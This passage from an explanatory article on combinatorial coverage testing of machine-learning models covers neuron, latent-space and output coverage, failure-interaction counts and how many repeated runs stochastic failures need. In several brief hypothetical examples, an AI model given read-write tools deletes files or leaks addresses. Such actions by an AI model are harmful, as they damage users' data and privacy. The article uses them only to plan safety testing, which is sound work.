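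The classifier did worse on uncovered images at every angle, which supports using them as a hard test set. But the share of rotated pairs absent from training barely changed as accuracy fell sharply, so checking only for new combinations would have given a team little warning. Only the reverse measure, the share of training pairs absent from the rotated images, rose steadily as accuracy fell. At 90°, the two figures imply that the rotated images contained about a fifth fewer pairs than the upright ones.

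Most errors also occurred on covered images. Uncovered images accounted for about 7 per cent of the errors at 15° and about a third at 90°. The four factors don't include the angle, and only the learned factor depends much on it. When the researchers left the learned factor out, they found no correlation between coverage and errors. The digit is one of the factors, so a tester needs to know the correct digit before deciding whether an image is covered.

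A second experiment compared a classifier trained on digits rotated by 15° with one trained on digits at 0°, 15° and 30°. On test images at 30°, 45° and 60°, the second classifier had fewer uncovered images (232 rather than 1,337) and was more accurate on the covered ones (85 rather than 75 per cent). Better coverage may not explain the higher accuracy, because the second classifier's training set was also larger (12,000 images rather than 9,000) and included digits at 30°, one of the test angles.

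Adding the missing combinations to training did not reliably help either. Further training on uncovered images alone did not improve results, and mixing them into a random sample made results worse, but mixing in images from the same squares of the compressed description helped. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* later used missing combinations to choose which records to label in six small datasets, with mixed results. Its best coverage-based method, which also considered the model's uncertainty, came first in six comparisons, while an established method that doesn't use coverage came first in seven.

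### How often a combination occurs

Coverage is the same whether a combination appears once or a thousand times. One test is enough to reveal a software fault that a combination always triggers, but a model may learn little from a combination that appears only once in its training data. In the invented driving data, pedestrians on clear nights make up 5 per cent of training images but 30 per cent of deployment images. Set-difference coverage doesn't detect this difference because both datasets contain all the pairs involved.

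*Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of this kind of imbalance, or skew, using several classical learning algorithms on one public dataset. Skew could raise or lower performance. Methods that rank features by their importance to a model did not predict the effect of skew, so a tester can't safely check only the top-ranked features. Adding data did not always help, possibly because new data from the same source tends to have the same skew. If the driving team collects ten times as many images in the same way, pedestrians on clear nights will still be about 5 per cent of them. A pilot on one dataset can't show how common these effects are, or whether large neural networks behave the same way.

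*Combination frequency differencing* measures how much more often a combination occurs in one class of data than in another. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) introduced it in a December 2021 NIST draft that was still in development in January 2025. They applied it to physical unclonable functions, circuits whose tiny manufacturing differences make each chip respond to a string of bits in its own way. They looked for combinations of input bits with an unusually strong influence on the response, since these may make it easier for an attacker to train a model that imitates the chip. They also showed that the frequency differences can serve as a simple classifier. In the conference version, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022) describe the circuit results as preliminary.

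A tester could use the same idea to compare failures with successes. Suppose the detector gets 100 of the 1,000 deployment images wrong, including 30 of the 80 taken on rainy nights. Rainy-night images then make up 30 per cent of the failures and about 6 per cent of the successes, a gap of 24 percentage points. But if 80 of the 100 failures occurred at night, in all weathers, night alone has a gap of 47 points, so the pair may stand out mainly because the detector is bad at night. A large gap is a reason to investigate a combination, but it doesn't establish an interaction.

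### What an absent combination means

Neither dataset in the driving example has a cyclist at night. Set-difference coverage doesn't flag this pair because it counts only combinations that have already occurred in deployment. Declaring the pair impossible would raise the training data's coverage without adding images, much as an excessive constraint raises a test suite's coverage.

Some absent combinations are impossible. In the digit experiment, a 1 never has a closed loop, because the researchers assigned loops only to 0, 6, 8 and 9. More often, combinations are absent because of how people collected the data. A hospital may have no X-rays of infants because a children's hospital nearby treats them. People who label street scenes may overlook cyclists in the dark for the same reason the detector does, leaving the combination in the pictures but missing from the count.

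A missing combination will not necessarily cause an error. In their draft on coverage differences, Kuhn and colleagues call missing combinations "likely triggers of errors" because nobody has tested them. But the digit classifier was right on 81 per cent of the uncovered images at 15°, and wrong on 79 per cent of the covered ones at 90°. A model that has learned to recognise cyclists by day and pedestrians at night may also recognise cyclists at night. The team could test this by photographing volunteers cycling on a closed road after dark, then comparing the detector's error rate on those images with its rates for cyclists by day and pedestrians at night.

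## Using neurons, latent variables and outputs as test factors

A tester can list conditions such as rain, darkness and cyclists and combine them in a simulator, or paste objects into one picture as LV-CIT does. No such list exists for everything that makes one handwritten 7 harder to read than another. Some researchers have therefore taken their test factors from the neurons of the network under test, the latent variables of a second network trained on the same images, or properties of the tested model's output. The tester then doesn't have to name conditions, but often can't tell what a combination means or whether any input can produce it.

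### Combinations of neurons

A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a number, its activation. Kexin Pei and colleagues introduced *neuron coverage* in 2017 with the testing tool DeepXplore. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold in at least one test. Full coverage can be very easy to achieve. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), Sekhon and Fleming fully covered LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, with two images.

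DeepCT, which Lei Ma and colleagues proposed in 2018, looks at combinations of neurons instead. It works within one layer of the network at a time:

1. Run the tests and record the activation of every neuron in the layer.
2. Divide the activations into levels. The simplest choice is two, active and inactive.
3. Count the combinations of levels that occur among each pair, or larger group, of neurons.
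4. Search for new inputs that produce the missing combinations.

A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, which gives 19,800 two-way combinations if each neuron has two levels. By the formula for on/off factors, ten patterns of activity are enough to contain them all. But the tester has to find an input that produces each pattern, and many patterns may have no such input.

Suppose neuron A is active when an image's average brightness is above 50 per cent, and neuron B when it is above 80 per cent. No image can make B active and A inactive. This is easy to see because both neurons depend only on average brightness. In a real layer, each neuron depends on many others, and the rules that exclude combinations follow from the network's weights and are hard to see. A constraint solver can search for these rules in a small network, but it soon becomes too slow as the network grows. Even if the solver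 finds an input that produces a missing combination, that input may be noise that no camera would record.

The highest achievable coverage of neuron combinations is therefore unknown. Sekhon and Fleming tried a variant that examines two neurons in one layer together with one in the next. On LeNet-1, 550 generated images reached only about 11.6 per cent coverage, because most of the images activated every neuron. The remaining 88 per cent of combinations could be untested behaviour, or many of them could be impossible.

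On average over three small digit classifiers, 88 per cent of their generated images made the classifiers disagree. They compare this with less than 10 per cent of 10,000 images for DeepCT on a network of similar size. However, their search aimed for disagreement as well as coverage, so the comparison doesn't show that the new coverage measure caused the difference.

### Whether neuron coverage predicts errors

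The early case for neuron coverage rested partly on experiments in which adding adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly to fool a model, increased coverage. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, pointed out that these experiments also increased the number of images. They repeated the comparison with a measure that divides each neuron's range into 1,000 sections:

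| Test set | Sections covered |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary images | 58.5% |
| The same, plus 5,000 adversarial images | 63.8% |
| The same, plus 5,000 more ordinary images | 64.5% |

The ordinary images raised coverage slightly more than the adversarial ones. Chen and colleagues then compared test sets of equal size on nine pairings of datasets and models. Five measures of neuron coverage generally had at most a weak positive correlation with the share of images that revealed errors. A measure of how much the network's activity differs from its activity on training data had at least a moderate correlation in more than half the cases.

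DeepCT's measure was not among those tested, so this is only indirect evidence against it. Combinations of neurons might predict errors better than single neurons do, but showing this would require comparing the two using the same number of tests.

Invalid inputs can also raise neuron coverage, so higher coverage does not always mean better tests. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) gives an example in which valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 of LeNet-1's 52 neurons. Adding invalid images, which no longer resembled the training data, raised the total to 42. A neural network processes invalid inputs with the same neurons as valid ones, whereas ordinary software usually handles them in separate error-handling code.

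*TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) cites three studies that found no significant correlation between neuron or layer coverage and errors. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers and still lists the relationship between this kind of coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

Even if the correlation were perfect, developers couldn't tell from "neuron 12 active, neuron 40 inactive" which photographs to collect. Retraining also changes what each neuron responds to, so they can't track the same combination from one version of the model to the next.

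### Regions of a latent space

In a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), an encoder network compresses an image into a few latent variables, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and pushes each latent variable towards a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero. The tester can then pick a new value for each latent variable from this distribution, and the decoder turns these values into a new image.

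In simple cases, latent variables correspond to features that people recognise. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, trained a VAE on artificial 4,096-pixel images of shapes. Five of its six latent variables appeared to control horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. The sixth had no visible effect, so testers can ignore it. But the dataset's creators had built it from exactly those five features. Dola and colleagues acknowledge that no method can reliably count or identify the features in a latent space for ordinary photographs.

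Their framework, Input Distribution Coverage (IDC), measures which combinations of latent values a test set contains:

1. Discard images that a separate detector considers too unlike the training data.
2. Encode the remaining images as latent variables.
3. Divide each variable's range into regions, and record which region each image falls into.
4. Count the *t*-way combinations of regions that occur, as a share of those that are possible.

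The regions all have equal probability. With four regions, the boundaries are at about −0.67, 0 and 0.67, so a quarter of the bell curve lies in each. If the regions had equal width instead, the outer ones would be almost empty. The drawback is that the outer regions are very wide. With 20 regions, the last one starts at about 1.64, so values of 1.7 and 4 both count as covering it, although 4 is far rarer.

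Dola and colleagues report that test sets with higher IDC coverage tend to contain more inputs that reveal faults. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues examined this on seven models and six image collections. The relationship was strong, but its shape differed widely between models, so 80 per cent coverage may be good for one model and poor for another. When they used coverage to predict the share of faults detected, fitting each model separately, the typical error was about 18 percentage points. The typical error was 9 points for another method, which alters copies of the model and checks how many of the alterations the test set detects.

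### Keeping tests within a probability band

*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) adapts this way of measuring tests to generate them. It builds a covering array whose factors are latent variables and whose levels are regions, then decodes each row into an image. The tester can also choose how common or rare the images should be.

For this it uses a point's distance from the centre of the latent space, *r* = √(*z*₁² + … + *z*ₖ²), where *z*₁ to *z*ₖ are the latent variables. If these variables follow the bell curve, the tester knows the probability of any range of distances and can turn a probability band into a constraint on *r*.

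For two latent variables, the middle 97 per cent of distances from the centre ends at 2.898 and the middle 99 per cent at 3.255. To cover the band between them, a tester needs points in the ring from 2.898 to 3.255. There is also a tiny ring near the centre, because points can be unusually close to it, and the program builds a separate array for that ring.

With four regions per variable, there are 16 pairs of regions. The four pairs around the centre extend only 0.95 from it, so they can't contain a point in the outer ring. The other 12 can, and the array must cover them. This is a constrained covering array with a distance rule instead of forbidden pairs. The rule is explicit, unlike the hidden rules between neurons, so a solver can determine which combinations are possible.

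To make a test for "*z*₁ between −0.67 and 0, *z*₂ above 0.67", the program picks a random point in that area. If the point is outside the ring where *z*₁² + *z*₂² is between 8.40 and 10.60, a solver finds another in the area that is inside the ring. For example, (−0.2, 3.0) qualifies because the squares of its coordinates add up to 9.04.

All latent variables have the same regions, and the distance doesn't depend on their order, so shuffling the columns gives another valid array almost immediately. The same array also works for any dataset with the same number of latent variables, so one made for digits might be used to generate pictures of runways. This is convenient, but it means the array contains no information about what matters on a runway.

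CIT4DNN improves on random sampling most for rare images. For digits in the band from 99.99 to 99.9999 per cent, random sampling drew 1.5 billion points in an hour and covered 88 per cent of the possible triples, while CIT4DNN covered all of them with about 16,100 tests in 74 seconds.

Some evidence suggests that these arrays also vary features that people can name. Dola and colleagues compared CIT4DNN with DeepHyperion-CS, which deliberately varies a digit's brightness, slant and number of pen movements. A CIT4DNN suite with both common and rare images covered more combinations of these features than DeepHyperion-CS did, and took under two minutes rather than an hour. The comparison was limited to handwritten digits, and three features already describe much of how a digit looks.

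### What the generated images revealed

Dola and colleagues tested CIT4DNN on five image collections, with 20 regions per variable and strength 3. They trained or obtained two models for each collection and counted a failure when the two disagreed. For steering and heading angles, the outputs had to point in opposite directions and differ by more than 5 per cent of the range. The figures are averages over ten runs:

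| Images | Latent variables | Failures in the common band (middle 99%) | Failures in the rare band (99.99–99.9999%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 9 | 768 of 14,658 (5.2%) | 3,145 of 16,073 (19.6%) |
| Clothing | 12 | 4,341 of 17,777 (24.4%) | 4,953 of 18,366 (27.0%) |
| Digits in street scenes | 30 | 5,537 of 29,702 (18.6%) | 7,320 of 29,717 (24.6%) |
| Runways | 8 | 1,739 of 13,504 (12.9%) | 2,626 of 15,446 (17.0%) |
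| Simulated driving | 23 | 1,567 of 26,028 (6.0%) | 1,559 of 26,071 (6.0%) |

The failure rate was higher for rare images in every collection except simulated driving. Dola and colleagues take this as a sign that faults are more frequent on rarer inputs. That would make sense, since a model has had little training on rare inputs.

The decoder was also trained on few of them, so it may generate them badly. If a generated 7 is so smudged that it could be a 1, two good classifiers may label it differently even though neither is faulty. Dola and colleagues checked realism with standard scores and by inspecting samples themselves, but only in the common band. They don't report the share of invalid images for any band.

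The realism check found CIT4DNN's images as realistic as random images from the same VAE, so a poor VAE produces poor tests. About 90 per cent of the real test images in the runway collection had a generated image close to them, but only 27 per cent did for simulated driving. A suite can therefore cover every triple of latent regions and still contain nothing similar to most of the real driving test images.

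For both digits and clothing, the two classifiers disagreed more often on generated images from the common band than on real test images. The digit classifiers disagreed on 5.2 per cent of the generated images. On real images they were 99.05 and 98.53 per cent accurate, and they can disagree only when at least one is wrong, so they disagreed on at most 2.4 per cent. For clothing, the corresponding figures are 24.4 per cent and at most 14.2 per cent. The array may contain difficult combinations that are rare among real images, or the generated images may be less clear. If several people labelled a sample of the disagreements from each band, the team could estimate how much each explanation contributes.

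Disagreement is also a weak oracle because it misses every mistake that both models make. Sekhon and Fleming saw this kind of oracle pass some inputs that all the models misread in the same way and flag some correct inputs as failures.

### Rejecting invalid images without losing rare ones

In 2021, Dola and colleagues used a VAE to decide which generated images were valid. They trained it on the same data as the classifier, estimated how probable each test image was, and rejected those below a threshold. To set the threshold, they took a second dataset with different content, such as pictures of clothes for a digit classifier, and chose the value that best separated the two datasets. By this standard, an average of 42 per cent of the images from three earlier test generators were invalid, and in the worst case all of them were. CIT4DNN works differently from those generators, so this figure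 is weak evidence about the validity of its images.

A threshold chosen to separate digits from shirts may do badly at separating unusual digits from garbled ones, which is much harder. A low probability means that the training data contained few similar images, so the filter removes the inputs on which the classifier is most likely to fail.

Dola and colleagues (2024) give an example of a rare input that matters, a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect the white side of a lorry against a bright sky. A strict filter could discard that combination. CIT4DNN instead lets testers aim for rare images, but its developers expect that images will stop resembling real ones at some distance from the centre, and they left finding that distance for future work. In the meantime, a team could have people sort improbable images instead of deleting them.

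More recent methods often start from real images. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025), in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, encode a real image and another from a different class, move 10 to 30 per cent of the way from the first to the second, and decode the result. In a test on ten original digits with 30,000 variants each, the classifier LeNet-5 misclassified 21 per cent of variants after a 10 per cent move and 44 per cent after a 30 per cent move. Ten people rated the realism of a sample of the altered digits and objects. Even images made with 30 per cent moves averaged more than 3 out of 4, while most averages for four older methods were below 2.

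However, the raters judged how closely each image resembled its original, not which digit or object it showed, so some of the apparent errors may be images that had begun to look like the other class. Duan and colleagues' method also doesn't guarantee to cover any set of combinations, and they didn't compare it with CIT4DNN.

In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks Using Gradient-Based Search*, also presented in 2025, Speth, Jasper and colleagues checked a latent-space method by using it to find faults they had planted in a model. They recommend using such tests alongside expert-designed ones, because experts may overlook some defects. This seems the right role for latent variables at present. Once a test fails, someone can decode several more images from the same regions of the latent space, look for what they have in common, and give it a name that testers can use.

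### Covering combinations of outputs

In *Reverse N-Wise Output-Oriented Testing for AI/ML and Quantum Computing Systems*, Rihani (2026) proposes using output properties as the factors. An *output covering array* contains every *t*-way combination of output levels that at least one input can produce. For each row of the array, a program searches for an input that produces those levels.

Rihani tried this on a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model combines many decision trees and is not a neural network. Its outputs have five factors: the prediction, which has two levels, and confidence, calibration, fairness by sex and fairness by age, which have three levels each. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right. These factors give 78 pairs of levels and 162 full combinations.

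A combination such as "high confidence, favours men" is easier to understand than a combination of neurons or latent variables. But nobody knows in advance which combinations are possible. The lowest confidence level, "below 0.4", can't occur if confidence means the probability of the answer the model chose, since the likelier of two answers has a probability of at least 0.5. If confidence means the probability of a high income, a value below 0.4 can't occur with a prediction of high income under the usual cut-off of 0.5. Most cases are harder to settle because they depend on everything the model has learned.

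The search can begin with 200 candidate inputs, score each by how many output properties differ from the target, and vary the best ones for up to 100 rounds. Success shows that the combination is possible, but failure doesn't show that it is impossible, because the search may have missed it. The score also gives little guidance, since an input that reaches a confidence of 0.69 scores no better than one that reaches 0.41 when the target is at least 0.7.

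Coverage can be lower than the share of rows for which the search succeeds, although Rihani states that it will be at least that share. In the assistant's 12-test array, removing tests 4 and 12 leaves 83 per cent of the rows but only 40 of the 49 pairs, or 82 per cent.

Rihani notes that two of the factors, calibration and fairness, are properties of many predictions taken together, yet the search looks for one input per row. A single prediction can't show whether a model is overconfident in general. Testing these properties would need a batch of inputs, which makes the search larger.

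In the experiment, 189 output-directed tests detected all eight planted faults, while 189 random tests detected six. An ordinary covering array over the inputs detected three, but used only 25 tests. Some of the reported figures don't fit together. The output-directed suite has 189 tests, but testing every full combination of outputs once would take at most 162, and covering only the pairs should take far fewer. The paper also reports 322 covered combinations per test, although only 78 pairs exist. The results need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

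The search may also return a record that fits nobody, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate and 30 years of work experience. A penalty for implausible records would prevent this, but if it is too strict, the tests will leave out real people with unusual lives. When the search does find a realistic record that produces a harmful combination of outputs, the tester still has to vary the record or remove parts of it to learn which conditions caused that combination.

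## Interaction strength and failure rates in neural models

Covering arrays work best when a few factors are enough to trigger a failure and a harmful combination triggers it every time. Studies of ordinary software support the first condition, and a faulty line of code usually fails whenever the program reaches it in the same state, but testers can't assume that either condition holds in a neural model.

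### How many conditions a software failure needs

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system that stores and processes scientific data to find how many conditions it took to trigger each failure. They compared the results with earlier counts for recalled medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. No failure needed more than six conditions.

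In their NIST tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues added network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance program, whose faults researchers had planted. The table gives the percentage of failures that need at most the stated number of conditions:

| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
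| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Testing all pairs would therefore have caught between 53 and 97 per cent of the failures, depending on the system. SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, presented data on more systems, including the database MySQL, and also reported no failure that involved more than six variables. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance, although this does not guarantee finding every defect.

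These counts include only failures that somebody noticed and could explain. Only 109 of 342 medical device recalls came with enough detail. A failure that needs eight conditions is rare in use and less likely to be reported, so complicated failures may be more common than the table suggests. But some browser and server reports didn't make clear whether a condition mattered. The counts include such conditions, so some failures listed as needing six conditions may need fewer.

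The 2004 comparison also included an early AI system, an expert system that planned operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Testing all pairs of inputs found more than 80 per cent of the faults that led to wrong plans or no plan, but only about half of the faults in the planner's engine and interface. Nobody had counted how many conditions it took to trigger the remaining faults.

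### From program branches to neural networks

The way programs branch probably explains much of this pattern. Kuhn and colleagues looked at 7,685 "if" and "while" statements in aircraft software. About 74 per cent depended on a single variable, 94 per cent on at most two and 99 per cent on at most four, though one depended on 19. To reach a faulty line behind a few such branches, an input only has to meet the conditions that lead to it. Nested branches combine their conditions, as in the program that fails when the pressure is low and the volume is high. This may be why most of the systems in the table have more complicated failures than their branches would suggest. Kuhn and colleagues also suspect that testers remove the simple faults first. The medical devices don't fit that explanation well, because they were already on the market and still had some of the simplest failures.

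Each neuron in a neural network adds up many inputs, rather than checking one or two variables as a program branch might, so a failure can result from many small influences. Suppose ten on/off conditions, such as rain, glare and a dark coat, each lower a pedestrian detector's confidence slightly, and it misses the pedestrian when at least seven are present. This happens in 176 of the 1,024 possible combinations, or 17 per cent. The six-test array from the beginning includes a test with all ten conditions on, so it finds the failure. If the tester swaps "on" and "off" throughout, the array still covers every pair, but one test now has no conditions on and the others have six each, so all six pass. Six random tests would have had about a 68 per cent chance of finding the failure.

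This detector is invented, and training can also produce a model that fails because of just two conditions. Only a count of real failures could show which is more typical, and nobody appears to have made one for neural networks. The closest study is by Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024), who examined predictions in datasets on income, mushrooms and breast cancer. They scored each feature's contribution to a prediction, then looked for the smallest set of features that determined it. In most cases, a subset was enough. But none of their three kinds of model was a neural network, and they studied predictions in general rather than failures. One kind, logistic regression, adds up the contributions of its features, so a few strong features can determine its prediction without interacting.

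A team could make a similar count by taking failures of its own model and undoing one condition at a time, as in adaptive testing. The result would depend on how the team had defined its factors. A failure that needs rain, darkness and a dirty lens has strength 3 if these are separate factors, but strength 1 if they are combined into a single level called "poor visibility". Counts from different programs are easier to compare because the code determines a program's variables.

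### When a harmful combination fails only sometimes

If a combination fails in a share *p* of runs, the probability of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), where ln is the natural logarithm:

| Failure rate | Runs of each test | Runs for the 12-test array |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 60 |
| 12% | 24 | 288 |
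| 1% | 299 | 3,588 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 35,940 |

If all 3,588 runs pass, 299 for each of the twelve tests, the team has fairly strong evidence that no test has a failure rate of 1 per cent or more, since any such test would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once. But if there are several problems, the team may not find them all. If three tests each fail 1 per cent of the time, the chance that all three fail at least once is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. A test that passes all 299 runs probably has a failure rate below 1 per cent, but it could still fail occasionally.

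The runs also have to be independent. An image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same image, so the tester needs 299 different images that meet the required conditions. Likewise, 299 runs of the assistant on the same Finnish document provide little evidence about other Finnish documents.

With this many runs, there is much less reason to use a small array. Each run contains only one of the assistant's 12 valid pairs of task and document, so any design that includes each pair in 299 runs needs at least 3,588 runs. The team could run the three tests with the hazardous document 299 times each, the nine others with simulated tools 100 times each, and the remaining 36 valid tests 50 times each. This takes 3,597 runs, nine more than the minimum, and covers all 48 valid tests instead of 12. Every valid pair occurs in at least 299 runs, and every valid triple in at least 100.

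Testing at higher strength quickly becomes impractical. A six-way array for factors with four levels has at least 4⁶ = 4,096 tests, so running each test 299 times would take more than 1.2 million runs.

Proving that two conditions interact takes many more runs than finding a failure. In the earlier example of leaked addresses, the leak rate was 2 per cent with neither condition, 4 and 6 per cent with each condition alone, and 12 per cent with both. Twenty-four runs with both conditions give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one leak. To show that the joint effect is more than additive, the tester has to estimate the excess, 12 − 6 − 4 + 2 = 4 percentage points, from four uncertain rates. With *n* runs for each of the four combinations, the variance of this estimate is 0.22/*n*. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the interaction at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the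 tester needs about 1,080 runs per combination, or 4,320 in all.

### Random results in locating and detecting arrays

With a locating array, a single chance pass can lead the tester to blame the wrong combination. In the assistant's 17-test array, three tests combine "summarise" with the isolated environment, and two of those also use simulated tools. If that pair is the harmful one and fails 90 per cent of the time, there is an 8 per cent chance that the two tests with simulated tools fail and the third passes. The results would then match "summarise with simulated tools" perfectly, so the tester would have no sign of the error.

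Detecting arrays lose their main safety advantage when a harmful combination causes failures in only some runs, because a single chance pass rules it out as a cause of failure. Suppose a model given read-write tools and a foreign-language document deletes files in half of all runs. Three tests in the 24-test array include that pair, and the probability that at least one of them passes is seven in eight.

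Repetition helps if harmless tests never fail. The tester can run each test several times and count it as a failure if any run fails. If tests with the harmful pair fail in 50 per cent of runs, six runs of each test give a 95 per cent chance that all three tests with the pair fail at least once. At a 1 per cent failure rate, the same chance requires 406 runs of each test.

If harmless tests also fail occasionally, this rule produces false alarms. At a background failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a harmless test has a 33 per cent chance of failing at least once in 406 runs. The tester then has to compare failure rates instead of checking whether a test ever failed.

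A design can also tolerate some wrong results, as an error-correcting code does, if the patterns for different suspected interactions differ in more tests. If every two patterns differ in at least three tests, one wrong result still leaves the true pattern closest to the observed results. Six valid tests combine "summarise" with the isolated environment but not with simulated tools, so including three of them would separate the two suspected interactions in the example by at least three tests. But the rules allow only one test that combines "summarise" with the hazardous document, so the tester can only repeat that test. Wider separation alone also helps little when the failure rate is 1 per cent, because nearly every test that should fail will pass.

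Comparing many failure rates raises the number of false alarms. If all 49 valid pairs were harmless and the tester checked each at the 5 per cent level, about two or three would look harmful by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of about 0.1 per cent for each pair. The leak example would then need about 2,340 runs per condition instead of 1,080. Without the extra runs, the correction makes a harmful pair easier to miss, so a pair that falls short of the strict threshold may still be harmful. For safety testing, it is usually better to flag pairs with a lenient threshold and confirm them with new runs.

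### Predicting three changes from one or two

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) reduces the amount of testing in a different way, by measuring how well a model performs under one or two changes to its inputs and then predicting how well it will perform under three or four. These changes, or perturbations, shouldn't alter the correct answer. Examples include blurring a photograph or adding typos to a sentence. Each perturbation has six severity levels, from 0 (no change) to 5. A test applies one combination of levels to a whole dataset and measures the share of inputs that the model still gets right.

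Three perturbations give 6³ = 216 tests:

| Perturbations applied | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Two | 3 × 5² = 75 |
| Three | 5³ = 125 |

The simplest way to predict accuracy under combined perturbations is to assume that they act independently and multiply their individual accuracies. If the model gets 90% of images right after a change in contrast and 80% after a change in scale, it should get 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% right after both. If it gets 70% right after blur alone, it should get 50.4% right after all three.

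A chi-squared test checks whether the measured pairs fit this assumption. For each pair, it divides the squared difference between the measured and predicted scores by the variance expected from chance, *r*(1 − *r*)/*N*, where *r* is the predicted score and *N* is the number of inputs. If the predicted score is 0.72 and the model scores 0.66 on 1,000 images, the result is about 18, while chance alone would give about 1 on average. If the pairs pass the test, the tester can predict the 125 triples by multiplication.

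The multiplication rule needs a correction for models that make mistakes on unchanged inputs. One model in the study scored 82.2 per cent on unchanged road scenes. If two perturbations had no effect, the model would still score 82.2 per cent with either or both applied, but the rule predicts 0.822 × 0.822, or 67.6 per cent, for the two together. Dividing the product by the original score corrects the prediction to 82.2 per cent.

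A correct prediction of average accuracy can hide interactions in individual images. Suppose changing the contrast causes errors on 10 per cent of images, and changing the scale causes errors on the same images plus another 10 per cent. If the model gets 72 per cent right with both changes, the result fits the multiplication rule exactly (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). But the model now fails on 28 per cent of images, and only 20 per cent failed with either change alone, so at least 8 per cent fail only because of the combination.

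To allow for perturbations that aren't independent, Arif and colleagues use a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree checks a series of conditions, such as whether the blur is above level 2, and returns the average result of the training examples that match on those conditions. They train 100 trees on tests with at most two perturbations. To save more computation, the program runs each test in batches of 100 inputs and stops when the score stabilizes.

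### How accurate the predictions were

Arif and colleagues tried this on five tasks and ran all the tests as well, so that they could check the predictions:

| Task | Three perturbations | Accuracy on unchanged inputs | Model runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | brightness, zoom, motion blur | 98.4% | 73% |
| Small photographs | noise, brightness, image compression | 94.7% | 62% |
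| Road scenes | shift, scale, contrast | 82.2% | 73% |
| Traffic signs | darkening, transmission errors, blur | 97.6% | 83% |
| Pairs of questions | synonyms, typos, contractions | 91.2% | 58% |

Skipping the 125 triples saves 58 per cent of the model runs. Stopping early saved further runs on every task except the pairs of questions, bringing the total saving close to the paper's stated 60 to 80 per cent.

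Over 90 per cent of the predicted scores were within 0.1 of the measured ones. For the photographs and the pairs of questions, all were within 0.05. However, these figures include the 91 tests used to train the forest. If all the errors above 0.1 were among the triples, as many as 17 per cent of the triples could have errors that large.

The paper reports an error of less than 7 per cent for groups of tests, but the worst group exceeded this. For the 27 tests with all three perturbations at level 3 or above, the predicted average score was off by as much as 0.109. A forest is likely to be too optimistic about these tests, because a tree can only return averages of results in its training data and so can't predict a score below the lowest one it has learned from. If three severe changes together are worse than any two, the prediction will be too high. The direction of the reported errors is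 unclear, because the paper defines the error as the predicted score minus the actual one but describes positive errors as pessimistic.

Severe perturbations can also make an input unrecognisable, and a wrong answer on such an input doesn't indicate a fault in the model. Arif and colleagues therefore used the same method to predict how realistic the changed images would be. Their realism score was only a rough guide, since a person might still recognise what one photograph showed but not another with the same score.

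The results give some evidence that pairs explain much of the loss in average accuracy. For both three and four perturbations, training on the tests with the fewest perturbations also gave better predictions than training on the same number of random tests. But errors were larger and more variable for the digits and traffic signs. Arif and colleagues attribute this to combined effects that become harder to predict as the perturbations become more numerous and severe. They recommend adding a few tests with three perturbations when a team suspects such effects.

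### Predictions about tests that nobody may run

An average over a dataset can easily miss a rare but severe failure. Suppose a detector is expected to get 72 per cent of 10,000 images right after two changes, but it misses 30 more images than expected, all of them of cyclists with trailers. Its score falls by only 0.003, less than a thirtieth of a prediction error of 0.1. The chi-squared statistic for this pair of changes would be about 0.4, which is below the average expected by chance. The team would notice the problem only if it scored images of cyclists with trailers separately.

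Interactions that require three conditions can leave no trace at all in the pairs. Consider two invented detectors with the following scores:

| Changes | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Contrast | 90% | 90% |
| Scale | 80% | 80% |
| Blur | 70% | 70% |
| Contrast and scale | 72% | 72% |
| Contrast and blur | 63% | 63% |
| Scale and blur | 56% | 56% |
| All three | 50% | 5% |

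A method that uses only the first seven rows must make the same prediction for both detectors, so it will be off by at least 22 percentage points for one of them. A better learning algorithm or more images for those seven rows would not help.

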